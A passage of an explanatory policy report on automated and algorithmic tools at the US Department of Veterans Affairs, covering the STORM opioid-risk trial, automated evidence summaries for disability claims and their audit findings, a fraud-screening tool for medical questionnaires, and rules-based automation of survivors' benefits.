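Serious adverse events included overdoses, suicide-related events, falls and other accidents. Patients under the mandate received, on average, 0.5 more of the recommended precautions (95 percent confidence interval, 0.39 to 0.61).

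An odds ratio of 0.78 means the odds of dying were 22 percent lower under the mandate. The trial team compared the size of this effect to that of common drugs for preventing heart disease. But the raw death rates were almost the same, and the benefit appeared only after the team adjusted for the month, the medical center and the patients' characteristics.

A stepped-wedge trial needs some adjustment because the patients under the new policy always come later, when death rates may have changed for other reasons. The raw rates also make the old policy look somewhat safer than it was, because the team stopped following patients in the comparison group once their center switched, which left less time to count their deaths. Even so, the result depends more on the statistical model than it would in a trial that assigned patients to two groups at the same time.

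The team had planned to judge the mandate by serious adverse events and found no effect on them. It added deaths as an exploratory outcome after the trial had begun. This made sense because, as with REACH VET, closer attention can lead staff to record more events, whereas VHA's records capture deaths either way. But an effect on an outcome added later is weaker evidence than an effect on the planned outcome.

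The size of the effect is also puzzling. If the adjusted odds ratio is right, the mandate prevented about 1.4 deaths per 100 patients, while about 26 more patients per 100 had a review. If reviews alone explain the difference, they prevented five or six deaths for every 100 extra patients reviewed, in a population where about seven in 100 died. That seems implausibly large unless teams chose the patients in most danger. The mandate may also have worked in other ways. For example, prescribers who saw the "very high" label may have acted without waiting for a formal review. Or the true effect may be closer to the weak end of the interval, a 6 percent reduction in the odds.

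### A warning that made no difference

VHA randomised a second part of the policy. Half the medical centers received a notice with an added warning that a center would have to write an action plan and receive outside support if it had reviewed fewer than 97 percent of its very-high-risk patients after six months. Together with the two dates for widening the threshold, this divided the centers into four groups, as *Protocol for evaluating the nationwide implementation of the VA Stratification Tool* explains.

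PEPReC, the VA policy research center that oversaw the evaluation, wanted to test VHA's response to GAO's concern that VHA's policies were ambiguous. The policy was meant to specify a measure, a way of collecting it, a target and a consequence for missing the target, and PEPReC randomised the consequence.

In *Tracking implementation strategies in the randomized rollout*, Rogal, Chinman and colleagues (2020) surveyed the staff responsible for the reviews and obtained usable answers from 89 centers. They found no detectable difference in review completion between centers with and without the warning. The median center had reviewed 71 percent of its very-high-risk patients between July and September 2018, and at least three-quarters of the centers had reviewed less than 97 percent.

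Minegishi, Garrido and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Policy Evaluation of the Veterans Health Administration Stratification Tool*, followed patients until November 2019. They found no relationship between the warning and either deaths or opioid-related adverse events. They also found, unexpectedly, that patients at centers without the warning were more likely to have a review.

The test suggests that a sterner letter is a poor way to get more reviews done. It doesn't show that oversight is useless, because even the centers without the warning were under observation. Every center had the same target, and a national dashboard displayed all their completion rates. The warning added only the prospect of paperwork and help.

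Rogal and colleagues also tested whether any of 68 strategies were associated with higher completion rates. Centers that monitored and adjusted their practices completed reviews at 1.4 times the rate of those that didn't, after accounting for other differences. Initial training, regular sharing of lessons and adapting the process to local conditions were also associated with higher rates. These associations don't show that the strategies caused the higher rates, and testing 68 strategies would be expected to produce about three significant results by chance.

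Staff time was probably a bigger obstacle. The typical center in the survey had only 18 reviews to do under the 1 percent threshold. The trial team reported that widening the threshold strained clinicians and caused logistical problems at many centers. Fewer than a third of the additional patients had a review within 127 days, even though reviews were now mandatory.

### Patients with a new diagnosis of opioid use disorder

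A secondary analysis covered 28,251 patients diagnosed with opioid use disorder during the trial. Of these, 8,930 were diagnosed at a center that had already widened its threshold. Their odds of dying within 90 days were 1.74 times those of patients at centers that had not yet done so (95 percent confidence interval, 1.06 to 2.87). Serious adverse events did not change significantly.

The increase was largest among patients who had an opioid prescription before the diagnosis but not in the 90 days after it. Their odds of dying were 5.87 times those of comparable patients at centers that had not switched, but the interval is wide, from 1.85 to 18.58. The researchers made this comparison after the main analysis. The mandate may also have changed which patients lost their prescriptions, in which case the two groups were not alike.

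In *Case Review was Associated with Increased Mortality Among Patients Prescribed Opioids*, Darius Rastegar, a doctor commenting on the study for Boston University, suggests that deaths may have risen because prescribers stopped or cut opioids too quickly and because there was a lack of resources for treating people with a new diagnosis. Only 1.4 percent of all the patients died within 90 days, so the absolute rise was probably around one death per 100 patients, which is still a serious harm from a policy intended to prevent deaths.

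*Impact of Mandated Case Review Policy on Opioid Discontinuation and Mortality* (Li, Barr and colleagues, 2023) reports results for 10,685 trial patients on long-term opioid therapy. The mandate lowered the share who stopped taking opioids by 11.2 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 7.0 to 15.3) and lowered mortality by 3.3 points (1.0 to 5.6). The drop in discontinuation is surprising, since critics of risk scores usually worry that a high score will frighten prescribers into withdrawing treatment. The results are consistent with the idea that stopping opioids abruptly is dangerous, but Li and colleagues did not show that staying on opioids caused the fall in deaths. They suggest that keeping patients in care while improving their pain treatment may help.

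The same mandate can have opposite effects on different patients because it requires a review but leaves treatment to the clinicians. For a patient with long-standing pain, the team may supply naloxone, arrange an appointment and continue the prescription. If a patient turns out to have an addiction, the prescriber may stop the opioids before addiction treatment begins. The patient then faces withdrawal and may turn to street drugs. A longer review list could make this worse by taking up the time of the addiction specialists who would treat the patient.

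Suppose a mandate covers 9,000 patients with long-standing pain and 1,000 with newly diagnosed opioid use disorder. (These numbers are invented, but the effects are about the size of those in the trial.) The mandate reduces deaths among the pain patients from 630 to 490 but increases deaths among the newly diagnosed patients from 20 to 35. Total deaths fall from 650 to 525, so an evaluation of the whole group would show a clear success even though deaths among newly diagnosed patients rose by three-quarters.

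The two analyses are hard to combine because they covered different patients. The main trial included only patients with scores between the two thresholds, whereas the study of opioid use disorder included anyone with a new diagnosis, even some with no recent opioid prescription. A review can also lead to a diagnosis, so widening the threshold may have changed who entered the opioid use disorder study. The finding is a good reason to check that addiction treatment is ready before stopping a prescription, but it is weaker evidence that the reviews caused the deaths.

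It should also make VHA cautious about treating a lower opioid dose as proof of safety. *Orlando Veterans Affairs Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation (STORM)* (Hundley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) examined 17 patients whom the Orlando team had reviewed in 2018. The average daily dose fell by 90.9 percent over the following year, from the equivalent of 82.2 milligrams of morphine to 7.5. These figures exclude four patients who died within the year from causes unrelated to opioids. With no comparison group and only 13 patients left, the study can't show whether the reductions made anyone safer.

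### Equal scores, unequal risks

STORM does not use race or ethnicity as an input, but patients with similar scores can still have different outcome rates across racial and ethnic groups. *Differences in adverse outcomes across race and ethnicity among Veterans* covered 84,473 patients whose scores were just below the wider threshold. Among patients with similar scores, Black patients were less likely than White patients to have a recorded overdose or suicide-related event within six months. Black, Hispanic and Asian patients were less likely than White patients to die. Age differences between the groups explained part of the gap in deaths.

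With a single threshold, some White patients will therefore miss a review even though their real risk is higher than that of some Black patients who get one. This is unfair to those White patients if reviews save lives, but if a high score leads to patients losing their pain treatment, it is unfair to the Black patients who were in less danger than the model predicted. Overdoses that VHA never learned about could also explain some of the gap in recorded events, but not the gap in deaths.

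VA staff had been looking for such problems since 2019. *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* (List, Palevsky and colleagues, 2023) describes a test on the records of 4.2 million patients from 2014, with outcomes from 2015. Rates of missed events and needless flags differed by race. The test used anonymised data that lacked some of the variables in the working model, and some groups, such as American Indian patients, were too small for clear conclusions. By 2023 the staff were repeating the test with outcomes from 2018 and 2019. They also planned to compare remedies, including separate models or thresholds for each racial group.

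McElfresh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms*, distinguish technical validation, which checks whether a model predicts accurately and the software works, from clinical validation, which checks what happens to patients when clinicians use the model. They focus mainly on NarxCare, a commercial product that gives patients an overdose risk score from 0 to 999 and is reportedly used by 44 of the 54 US programs that monitor prescriptions of controlled drugs. They found three public studies of the score's accuracy, all based on patients from Ohio, Indiana and Michigan, and no clinical evaluation. NarxCare's marketing describes the score as a way to raise awareness, but its user guides recommend particular actions for particular scores.

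McElfresh and colleagues present STORM as the better example because researchers have tested its effects in a randomised trial. Several members of the McElfresh team work for the VA office behind STORM, but the team also criticises it. Its predictions were worse for veterans who were older, female or not White. As of 2023, its developers had updated the model only once, with data from 2014 and 2015, although AHRQ had described the recalibration as periodic. VHA has cut opioid prescribing sharply since those data were collected, so the patients who still receive opioids may differ from those in the old records. Drift is therefore a real possibility, and a trial result from 2018 to 2020 can't rule it out for later years.

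### STORM since the trial

VA still updates STORM daily and bases its team reviews on the scores, according to its *Report to the Office of Special Counsel* (2026). MeriTalk reported that VA's 2025 AI inventory lists STORM among its health uses and associates it with a 22 percent decrease in mortality. That number matches the trial's odds ratio, but the trial tested mandatory reviews for patients ranked between the top 1 and 5 percent by risk, over about four months. In its wording, VA attributes the result to use of the whole system.

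The later studies add little recent evidence. Li and colleagues reanalysed the original trial, and Hundley and colleagues described patients from its first year. Neither study can show how the reviews affect veterans whom STORM flags now.

In October 2025, VA investigators visited the Oklahoma City health care system after a whistleblower complained about its monitoring of patients on long-term opioids. They confirmed that primary care staff had sometimes failed to do required checks, and found a lack of knowledge about VHA's opioid data tools. They identified no harm to patients from the prescribing. They recommended that the health system train its staff to use the tools and improve how it monitors whether they do the checks.

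## Automated evidence summaries for disability claims

VBA's main claims-automation tool, Automated Decision Support (ADS), searches a veteran's records for evidence relevant to a disability claim and summarizes it. A VBA employee called a rater then decides the claim. ADS doesn't score veterans or rank them by risk. The War Horse, a news outlet that covers the military and veterans, reports that ADS is part of a $485 million contract with IBM. VBA uses ADS for more than 170 diagnostic codes, the numbers it assigns to medical conditions.

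Paul Shute, a former director of benefits automation at VA, explained the appeal of automation to The War Horse. He said about 86 percent of the time a claim was pending was spent gathering evidence, interpreting it and getting a decision to the veteran, while making the decision was one of the quickest parts.

### From the mailroom to the rater

A veteran who already has a disability rating for high blood pressure may ask for a higher one if the condition worsens. Ratings run from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten and determine the monthly payment. *VBA Automation Helps Serve Veterans More Efficiently & Equitably* (Gatti, 2024) describes how such a claim is processed. Gatti was then acting director of the VBA office that runs the automation. Her presentation lists text recognition, language models and a rules engine among the technologies, and the work appears to be divided among them roughly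 as follows.

| Step | What happens | Main method |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Software reads the typed or handwritten form, matches it to the veteran and creates the right type of claim | Machine learning |
| Sorting | Software checks whether ADS can handle the claim | Rules |
| Retrieval and extraction | Software collects medical and service records and pulls out diagnoses, readings and treatments | Machine learning and rules |
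| Summary | Software arranges the evidence by relevance and date | Machine learning and rules |
| Readiness check | Software compares the evidence with the criteria for that condition | Rules |
| Decision | A rater reviews the evidence and sets the rating | Human judgment |

The sorting rules exclude many claims. For example, ADS doesn't process a claim if VBA has previously denied the veteran's claim for the same condition, or if the service treatment records are missing. Claims involving military sexual trauma or the nerve disease ALS go to specialised queues. A claims processor gathers the evidence for any claim ADS can't handle.

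If the readiness check finds enough recent evidence, ADS marks the claim ready for decision and sends it to a rater. Otherwise, it orders a medical exam if it could review every condition in the claim. After the rater decides, another employee does what VA OIG (2025) calls a cursory review, generates the award and prepares the letter. A senior colleague usually must authorise the result before VBA pays.

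The extraction step is hard to classify as either machine learning or rules. OIG described the search engine behind the early blood pressure summaries as rules-based, while VBA emphasised its language models and text recognition. Both descriptions can be right, because a model can turn a scanned page into text and rules can then identify the blood pressure readings in it.

ADS also relies heavily on rules for presumptive claims, in which VA assumes that military service caused the illness. Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* reports an example that Margarita Devlin, a senior VBA official, gave lawmakers. For a Navy veteran, ADS can check whether the ship came within 12 nautical miles of certain areas and whether the dates of service qualify. The employee then sees screens showing which requirements the veteran has met.

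### What inspectors found in 60 blood pressure claims

VBA began the project in December 2021 at its office in Boise, Idaho. It chose claims for higher disability ratings for high blood pressure because the criteria were objective. VA OIG's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023) used two random samples from the 183 claims the project completed by September 2022. Inspectors added the second after VBA told them it had changed the search engine.

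| | December 2021 to May 2022 | June to September 2022 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims completed | 97 | 86 | 183 |
| Claims inspected | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Deficient summaries | 11 (37%) | 17 (57%) | 28 (47%) |
| Inaccurate decisions | 8 (27%) | 8 (27%) | 16 (27%) |

The increase in deficient summaries could easily be due to chance in samples this small, but there was no sign of improvement. Some summaries left out blood pressure readings or medications. Others had wrong readings or dates, or didn't show that a reading came from an emergency room visit, when a patient's blood pressure may be unusually high. One listed a reading dated 1 January 1902 for a veteran born in 1959, along with several oxygen levels that the software had mistaken for blood pressure.

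ADS also couldn't search every source a rater has to consider. It had no access to the viewer that displays health records from VA, the Defense Department and private providers, because the data were incompatible. Each summary carried a warning that raters had to check the missing sources themselves.

Most of the inaccurate decisions had a different cause. A blood pressure rating depends on the veteran's predominant reading, the most common or prevailing one. VBA's claims manual called for three readings at a disability exam, but in December 2021 a leader of the automation office emailed Boise that one could be enough if it was consistent with the other evidence and nothing indicated that the veteran was in distress at the time. Raters on the project told OIG that they would decide an automated claim differently from an ordinary one.

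VA's lawyers saw little legal risk in relying on a single reading, since the law doesn't prohibit it and raters must review all the evidence. VHA disagreed in a medical opinion, because many factors can affect any one reading. In January 2023, VBA settled on three readings for all claims. Its national quality staff then checked 35 automated cases that raters had decided using one reading, and 27 needed correcting.

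So 27 percent is not the software's error rate. Only 16 decisions were inaccurate, so at least 12 of the 28 deficient summaries went with an accurate decision. OIG also didn't inspect a matching sample of claims prepared by staff, which would have shown whether automated claims were worse. But the single-reading guidance came from the automation office and applied to its project, so the program is responsible for the errors even where the software worked. Deciding claims on one reading also made it possible to skip more exams, one of the ways automation is supposed to save time.

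### A perfect score from the internal reviewers

In June 2022, VBA began its own review of the summaries. It covered 167 of the 183 claims, including most of those in OIG's first sample, and reported 100 percent accuracy. The automation office had documented problems with the summaries as early as January 2022, but its leaders did not question that result. They couldn't explain to OIG why their reviewers had missed the deficiencies. One suggested that local quality staff may have been the wrong people to do the review because they weren't experts in automation.

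A contractor took over the reviews and by January 2023 had checked 37 summaries and found errors in all of them. By then VBA had added 56 more diagnostic codes and was processing automated claims at eight regional offices.

Checks on the decisions themselves were even more limited. VBA relied on its ordinary quality reviews, which sample claims of every kind. These had covered three of the project's 183 claims and found no errors. A program this small could produce repeated errors without affecting VBA's national accuracy figures.

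VBA objected that OIG had judged a prototype still in development, and that even after expansion the program handled less than 8 percent of blood pressure claims nationwide. It had also urged OIG to put a technologist on the inspection team. These are fair reasons not to apply the 2022 error rates to today's software. But VBA used the prototype on real claims, and it did not finalise its plan for testing the automation in stages until December 2022, a year after the project began.

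VBA also could not show how much time the project saved. It reported that automated claims took an average of 25.1 days, compared with 61.3 days under the traditional process. But staff may have given the project's claims priority, which would have sped them up even without the software. VBA's chief of quality sampling acknowledged the problem and warned that prioritizing everything would have the same effect as prioritizing nothing. OIG accepted that ADS reduced manual work, because it automated a step that employees used to do.

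OIG made four recommendations in September 2023. VA OIG lists all four as implemented, with these closure dates.

| Recommendation | Closed |
|---|---|
| Improve the technology and demonstrate progress toward accurate, complete summaries | 17 December 2025 |
| Communicate policy changes so that all claims staff have clear and consistent guidance | 12 November 2024 |
| Improve quality checks on summaries and final decisions, and monitor the results | 16 September 2025 |
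| Create or amend measures comparing processing times with and without automation | 17 December 2025 |

OIG closed the last of its four recommendations almost 27 months after the review, more than twice its one-year target. VBA kept expanding ADS in the meantime. By April 2024, when all four recommendations were still open, ADS covered 171 diagnostic codes. The closures are good evidence that VBA made changes, but they don't provide an error rate for the current summaries.

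### How a rater inherits an error

VBA accepted the third recommendation only in part. It argued that there was no direct link between the accuracy of decisions and the technology that supports them, because a rater always decides, but one of OIG's cases suggests that there is such a link.

A veteran had three blood pressure readings on the same day. The summary showed two of them, one of which was high enough for an increased rating. The rater appears to have relied on those two and granted the increase. The third reading, which was below the threshold, was in the veteran's treatment records but not in the summary. With only one qualifying reading out of three, the evidence didn't support the higher rating.

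This veteran gained from the error, but omitting high readings instead could have cost the veteran money. OIG also found that a rater had denied another claim too early, based on a single reading and without an exam.

Sandra Flint, who oversees VBA's field offices, told lawmakers in April 2026 that if information seems to be missing, the decision-maker can find it. That depends on the decision-maker noticing a problem. A reading dated 1902 is an obvious mistake, but if a summary lists two ordinary readings and omits a third, the decision-maker has no reason to look for it.

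A rater would have to search the whole file, which can run to thousands of pages, to catch such an omission reliably. ADS is meant to spare raters that search. Raters who trust the summary and check it less save more time, but more of its errors end up in their decisions. In 2022, raters told OIG that there was a risk of deciding a claim from the summary alone, despite the printed warning.

Jason Anderson, a rater who left VBA in May 2025, told The War Horse that ADS was "really hit or miss". It let him process more claims, but he often had to find what it had missed or fix its errors. VBA was also requiring overtime, which the new administration had raised from 20 to 25 hours a month. Tired staff have less time and attention to search a file that already has a summary.

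ADS also means one fewer person may review the file. In the traditional process, one employee collects the evidence and another decides the claim, so two people go through the file. When software collects the evidence, the rater may be the first person to look at it. The employees who handle the claim afterward mainly check the decision, the award and the letter, so they could miss an omission too.

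The readiness check can also pass errors along to the rater. If ADS wrongly treats an emergency room reading as adequate evidence, it marks the claim ready and doesn't order an exam. The rater can still request one, but must first notice that the existing evidence is weak.

VA had planned another tool, Smart Ratings Recommendation, that would propose a rating for the rater to approve. A rater using it could be misled by a wrong recommendation as well as by incomplete evidence. VA told The War Horse that it had paused the project indefinitely. For some survivors' benefits, however, VBA already lets software grant claims without a human decision.

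### Faster decisions and two accuracy figures

At a House hearing in April 2026, Devlin said the average time to process a claim had fallen by 42 percent since January 2025, from 141 days to 81. U.S. Medicine later reported an average of 77 days. VBA processed a record 3 million compensation and pension claims in fiscal year 2025, and Devlin partly credited automated tools, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims*.

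It is hard to say how much automation contributed. VBA hired more than 10,000 claims processors between 2021 and 2024, and by 2025 many of them were trained and experienced. It also required overtime for much of 2025. Insiders told The War Horse that automation, hiring and overtime had all played a part.

In VBA tests described in Gatti's presentation, automated retrieval saved an average of 10 minutes per claim on VHA medical record data and 70 minutes on scanned images. If ADS saved 80 minutes on every one of the 3 million claims, it would save 4 million hours a year, or the work of about 2,000 full-time employees. The real saving is smaller because there are many claims ADS can't handle. Even the generous estimate is well below what 10,000 new employees would add. But the estimate doesn't count waiting time, which automation also cuts by setting up most claims within 24 hours and ordering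 some exams within a day.

Devlin told the hearing that accuracy was above 94 percent, the highest in two years. Representative Tim Kennedy replied that this figure was for individual issues, and that accuracy for whole claims was 83.31 percent. The War Horse reported in May that the latest figures were about 94 percent for issues and 84 percent for whole claims.

The two figures differ because a claim can contain several issues, such as a bad knee, hearing loss and high blood pressure, and one mistake makes the whole claim inaccurate. If each issue has a 94 percent chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that a claim with n issues is entirely right is 0.94ⁿ. That is 83 percent for three issues, close to the figure Kennedy quoted, and 54 percent for ten. Real errors probably cluster in difficult claims, so these calculations only illustrate the effect.

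Flint defended the switch to counting issues because it lets VBA see where the mistakes are, whereas a score for the whole claim hides them. That is a good reason for managers to use the issue figure, but veterans who want to know whether VBA decided everything in their claim correctly need the whole-claim figure, which is lower. Neither figure separates claims prepared by ADS from the rest.

Both figures also depend on how well VBA's reviewers find mistakes. A specialist checks three to five random claims per rater each month, and a colleague audits some of those checks. In an older review of the separate national program that measures accuracy, VA OIG found that analysts emphasized procedural errors less than entitlement errors. Only claims where the first analyst found an entitlement error went to a second reviewer. An error that the first analyst missed would therefore go uncounted, making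 accuracy look better than it was.

Derek Debus, a lawyer who represents veterans, told The War Horse that the system was "like the police officers investigating themselves". He would rather count the appeals that succeed or send a claim back for another decision. Devlin told Congress that the share of decisions appealed had stayed at about 11 percent even as the total number rose. Appeals are a useful outside check, but they come late and rarely reveal errors in the veteran's favor. They also miss veterans who give up after a wrongful denial.

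### Whether automation is causing more errors

Complaints about wrong output have continued. Debus said that VA sometimes told his clients they had used the wrong forms when they hadn't. At the April hearing, Representative Maxine Dexter submitted a veteran's claim in which an explanation of the veteran's employability referred to Google. She said the text that followed appeared to be AI-generated. ADS collects evidence and isn't supposed to write decisions, so if Dexter is right, the text probably came from another tool.

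In July 2026, Thomas told a House subcommittee that the opacity of generative AI could make it harder for users, and even VA, to detect errors. He added that it can be hard to establish who is accountable for a decision made with such a system, which would complicate a veteran's appeal. VA expects generative AI to be able to take in documents, classify them and make preliminary decisions on claims. Thomas's concern therefore applies more to those plans than to the rules in ADS, which an auditor can read.

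Staffing problems add to the risk. Thomas described a severe shortage of AI expertise across the federal government and said VA was among the agencies struggling to attract and develop people with generative AI skills. VBA had also not fully carried out two of the ten recommendations GAO made in 2021 on training claims processors. According to The War Horse, federal hiring stopped in 2025 and VBA turned to overtime.

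The most serious charge came in November, in Hogan's (2026) investigation for the Howard Center for Investigative Journalism, *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar*. VA employees blamed an automated tool for mistakes in claims and said it could delay or deny benefits. Their accounts fit what OIG found in 2022 and what Anderson described. They are good evidence that automation still produces errors, but they can't show what share of VBA's errors it causes.

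VBA's accuracy figures are also inconclusive. Accuracy fell from close to 97 percent in early 2022, when ADS was a small project for one condition, to 90 percent by the end of the Biden administration, after VBA had extended the tool to 171 codes. The drop is consistent with the criticism of automation, but in the same years the PACT Act made many decisions more complicated, and VBA assigned thousands of inexperienced employees to them.

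Accuracy then rose to 94 percent by spring 2026, while ADS was still in wide use and claims were moving much faster. If automation were the main cause of errors, accuracy would probably not have recovered. But ADS could still have been causing errors if new raters were improving quickly enough to outweigh them. *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes* (Katz, 2026) points to another possible cause, the pressure to decide claims quickly.

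The sorting rules send previously denied and sensitive claims to staff, so ADS gets an easier mix and could look accurate for that reason alone. For a fair comparison, VBA could randomly send some of the claims that ADS can handle through the traditional process, then have reviewers check the decisions against the full files without knowing which had come with a summary. VHA's STORM trial shows that VA can randomise part of a national program. Without such a comparison, the evidence supports the claim that errors from ADS reach some decisions, but not that ADS has raised VBA's overall error rate.

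### Screening medical questionnaires for fraud

VBA is also developing a tool to look for signs of fraud in Disability Benefits Questionnaires, the standard forms on which clinicians record a veteran's diagnosis, test results and day-to-day functioning. Veterans can ask a private clinician to complete one, and some companies charge veterans for help or supply false evidence. VA OIG warned in *Without Effective Controls, Public Disability Benefits Questionnaires* (2024) that the public versions of the forms continued to pose a significant risk of fraud.

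James Smith, a VBA official, described the tool to a House subcommittee in February 2026. According to Task & Purpose's *VA responds to worries about new focus on ‘telltale signs’ of fraud*, the warning signs he listed included missing information in the signature block, an examiner based more than 100 miles from the veteran's home, and evidence that somebody had altered the form. VA says the system is "not an AI tool". It runs on Microsoft's Power BI data analysis software, and the signs Smith listed could all be written as simple rules. Air Force Times (2026) reports that the tool will also look for patterns in language, which may require more complex software.

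VA's tool will single out people's claims as suspicious, and its warning signs may be very common. *VA's DBQ Fraud Tool* (Ioannilli, 2026) reports OIG's estimate that 69 percent of about 31,900 completed claims had at least one fraud-risk indicator. If the tool flagged every claim with an indicator, investigators would still have to work out which few were fraudulent. Most of OIG's active investigations into compensation fraud concern outsiders who prey on veterans, and only about 3.7 percent target veterans themselves.

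The distance rule could cast suspicion on genuine claims. Andrew Tangen, who leads an association of county officials who help veterans with claims, supports automated screening but pointed out that many mental health providers work by video. A veteran in Minnesota might have a genuine examiner in Texas. According to a commentary in Small Wars Journal, VA itself has sent veterans from cities to rural clinics in neighboring states for exams. Rural veterans who travel to see a specialist would also come under suspicion.

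A flag would lead VA officials to investigate the claim and perhaps order a new medical exam, according to Ioannilli, a lawyer at a firm that represents veterans. VA has promised that it won't reduce or deny any claim or benefit because of the effort. That promise rules out an automatic penalty, but a flag could still delay a claim. A new exam could also produce evidence for a lower rating, which the rater would base on the exam rather than the flag.

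Smith told Congress that the tool could analyse more than a million questionnaires dating back to 2010, which alarmed veterans with existing awards. VA later said it would screen only new questionnaires and would not revisit finished claims. It is using the older forms to prepare the tool, which was not yet in use in early June 2026.

A veteran can appeal a decision on a claim, but a flag isn't a decision, so someone whose claim is still under investigation may have nothing to appeal and might not know that a flag caused the delay. Bradley Hennings, a partner at the law firm where Ioannilli works, argues that VA wants to flag claims and order new exams without a clear legal duty to the veteran before it acts. Disabled American Veterans (DAV) has asked VA how it developed the tool, how it would validate the tool before using it on veterans' files, and what safeguards protect veterans' rights.

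PolicyRisk's *Fraud Reduction And Uncovering Deception (FRAUD) in VA Disability Exams Act* describes a bill in Congress that would require VA to tell veterans if it suspected fraud in their questionnaire or claim. The bill would also generally bar VA from reopening a final decision without a related criminal conviction. A veteran with a pending claim would learn of the suspicion, but the protection against reopening would apply only once VA had made a final decision. The Senate had not passed its version by May 2026.

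## Survivors' benefits granted without a human decision

VBA's pension automation system can grant a survivor's claim, set the payment and write the decision letter before any employee looks at the case. VBA has taken end-to-end automation furthest in survivors' benefits, since a rater still decides each disability claim. OIG has reviewed the system twice. The software usually paid the main benefits correctly, but it mishandled one type of burial payment for months after the law changed. Almost every monthly benefit it granted came with a decision or letter that broke a legal or procedural requirement.

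### From the death certificate to the letter

The system began processing burial claims in April 2020. VBA staff told OIG that they started phasing in monthly death benefits that May, although a later VBA memo dates the first of these automated decisions to November 2019.

The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) describes how the system handles a claim for monthly benefits. After a survivor applies, the software scans the application and documents such as the death certificate, extracts data from them and applies its rules. If the claim passes every rule, the software produces the decision, authorizes the payment and generates the letter. Otherwise, the claim goes to staff at a center in Philadelphia.

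The software can grant a monthly benefit but can't deny one, because an employee takes over every claim it can't grant. On burial claims, it can also deny part of what a survivor asked for.

The Pension and Fiduciary Service, the part of VBA responsible for survivors' benefits, provides the rules, and VA's technology office turns them into code. Nobody trains a model to decide the claims. Claire Hillan Sosa, a disability lawyer quoted in Public Radio East's *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims* (2026), said that only some of VA's systems are technically AI.

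Pension automation is still relevant to AI oversight because it decides people's legal entitlements and nobody checks its decisions before payment. It should also be one of the easier systems to oversee, since it is rules-based. If VBA has trouble finding and fixing faults in this system, it will probably have more trouble with generative AI.

VA turned to automation because bereaved families were waiting a long time. VA says the average burial claim took 75 days in 2019 and 38 days by June 2023, while the number of claims waiting fell from about 37,000 to 10,000. OIG did not check those figures. VA also told Congress that pending claims for monthly death benefits fell from 29,299 in January 2025 to 9,349 in March 2026, according to GovCIO Media & Research. VA attributed that drop to prioritizing resources, so automation can't account for all of it.

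### Burial claims after a change in the law

VA can make three kinds of payment toward a veteran's burial. The first review, the VA Office of Inspector General's *Delays in Pension Automation Updates Led to Some Burial Transportation Benefits Being Incorrectly Processed* (2025), found very different results for each.

| Payment | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Burial allowance | Funeral costs, up to $2,000 if the death was connected to service and less if not | Correct in 90% of claims |
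| Plot allowance | A grave or other resting place outside a national or state cemetery | Correct in 95% of claims |
| Transport reimbursement | Moving the veteran's remains to the place of burial | Wrong in 79% of claims |

Inspectors drew a random sample of 150 claims that the software had completed between January 2023 and March 2024. They estimated from this sample that 83 percent of about 12,500 claims contained an error (90 percent confidence interval, 78 to 88 percent). About 16 percent of the claims left the survivor underpaid, by a total of about $1.9 million.

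OIG's 83 percent error rate covers only automated burial claims from eligible people with a funeral bill on file, the claims where transport costs are most likely to come up. Many of the errors cost the survivor nothing in the end.

The software can't read an itemised funeral bill, so it relies on the survivor's answer to a question on the form to identify transport costs. If the answer suggests there may be such costs, or if the survivor leaves the question blank, the software is supposed to pass that part of the claim to an employee, but it often didn't. In about 32 percent of claims, it denied a valid request for transport costs, and staff later corrected the error. In about 11 percent, VBA never paid the costs. In about 38 percent, the letter included no decision on transport. Some claims had more than one of these errors.

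In one case, a veteran's child applied in May 2023, left the transport question blank and enclosed a bill showing $495 in transport costs. The software paid the burial allowance ten days later but neither paid the $495 nor passed the claim to staff. VBA corrected the error in January 2025, after OIG pointed it out.

Transport errors of this kind account for only about $743,000 of the $1.9 million. The rest presumably came from burial and plot allowances, which are usually worth more, though the software got them wrong much less often. OIG did not pursue the burial allowance errors because they had several causes and might not reflect a systemic fault.

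The transport errors did have a common cause. For seven months, the software applied out-of-date rules to new claims. A law passed in January 2021 made many more families eligible for transport costs from 5 January 2023. The Pension and Fiduciary Service asked for a software update in August 2022, but neither it nor VA's lawyers had noticed how far the law widened eligibility. The lawyers caught the mistake in March 2023, and the corrected rules went live that August.

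VBA then had staff review about 5,600 claims in which the software might have wrongly denied transport costs, and they finished in February 2024. Being able to trace affected claims is an advantage of rules-based automation, but this search missed the child's claim. The software decided that claim in June 2023, within the affected period, and the $495 went unpaid for another year and a half. The search may have missed it because the software had never recorded a denial.

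VBA's own monthly checks had picked up the problem. In March 2023, they found errors in nine of 45 claims, and later reports kept finding them. By August 2022, the checks had also found that letters were missing decisions about transport. A report in October 2022 said the software needed changing, and another noted the same fault a year later. VBA went on sending faulty letters for more than two years after finding the fault. The request for a fix was still waiting in December 2024, because VA's technology office plans its work each quarter and VBA's other benefit programs compete for the same developers.

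OIG and VBA disagreed about a smaller group, about 7 percent of claims, in which the survivor ticked "no" to transport costs but enclosed a bill that included them. VBA replied that it couldn't pay for something a claimant said they hadn't paid for. But one section of VBA's own manual let a funeral bill count as a request for payment, while another required staff to deny the payment if the claimant had ticked "no". A manager in Philadelphia told inspectors that they would have paid, because the form is long and confusing and the bill shows the cost. VBA adopted that position in December 2024. An employee can use judgment when a form and a bill conflict, but the software couldn't read the bill, so it relied on the form.

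The VA Office of Inspector General had closed both of its recommendations by 3 September 2025, less than two months after publishing the review. VBA had rewritten the manual and requested three software changes, including one for forms that conflict with the bill.

### What the 2026 review found

Dependency and Indemnity Compensation is a monthly, tax-free payment to the surviving spouse, children or parents of a veteran whose death resulted from military service. Some survivors qualify on other grounds, for example if the veteran had a 100 percent disability rating at death. The 2026 review covered automated grants that depended on the cause of death.

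OIG estimated that the software made about 8,100 of these grants between September 2023 and August 2024. Inspectors examined 160 of them, in two random samples of 80. They drew one sample from grants where the death certificate listed hypertension (high blood pressure) as a cause or contributing cause of death, because early testing had suggested a higher risk of mistakes in those cases. They drew the other from grants involving all other causes of death.

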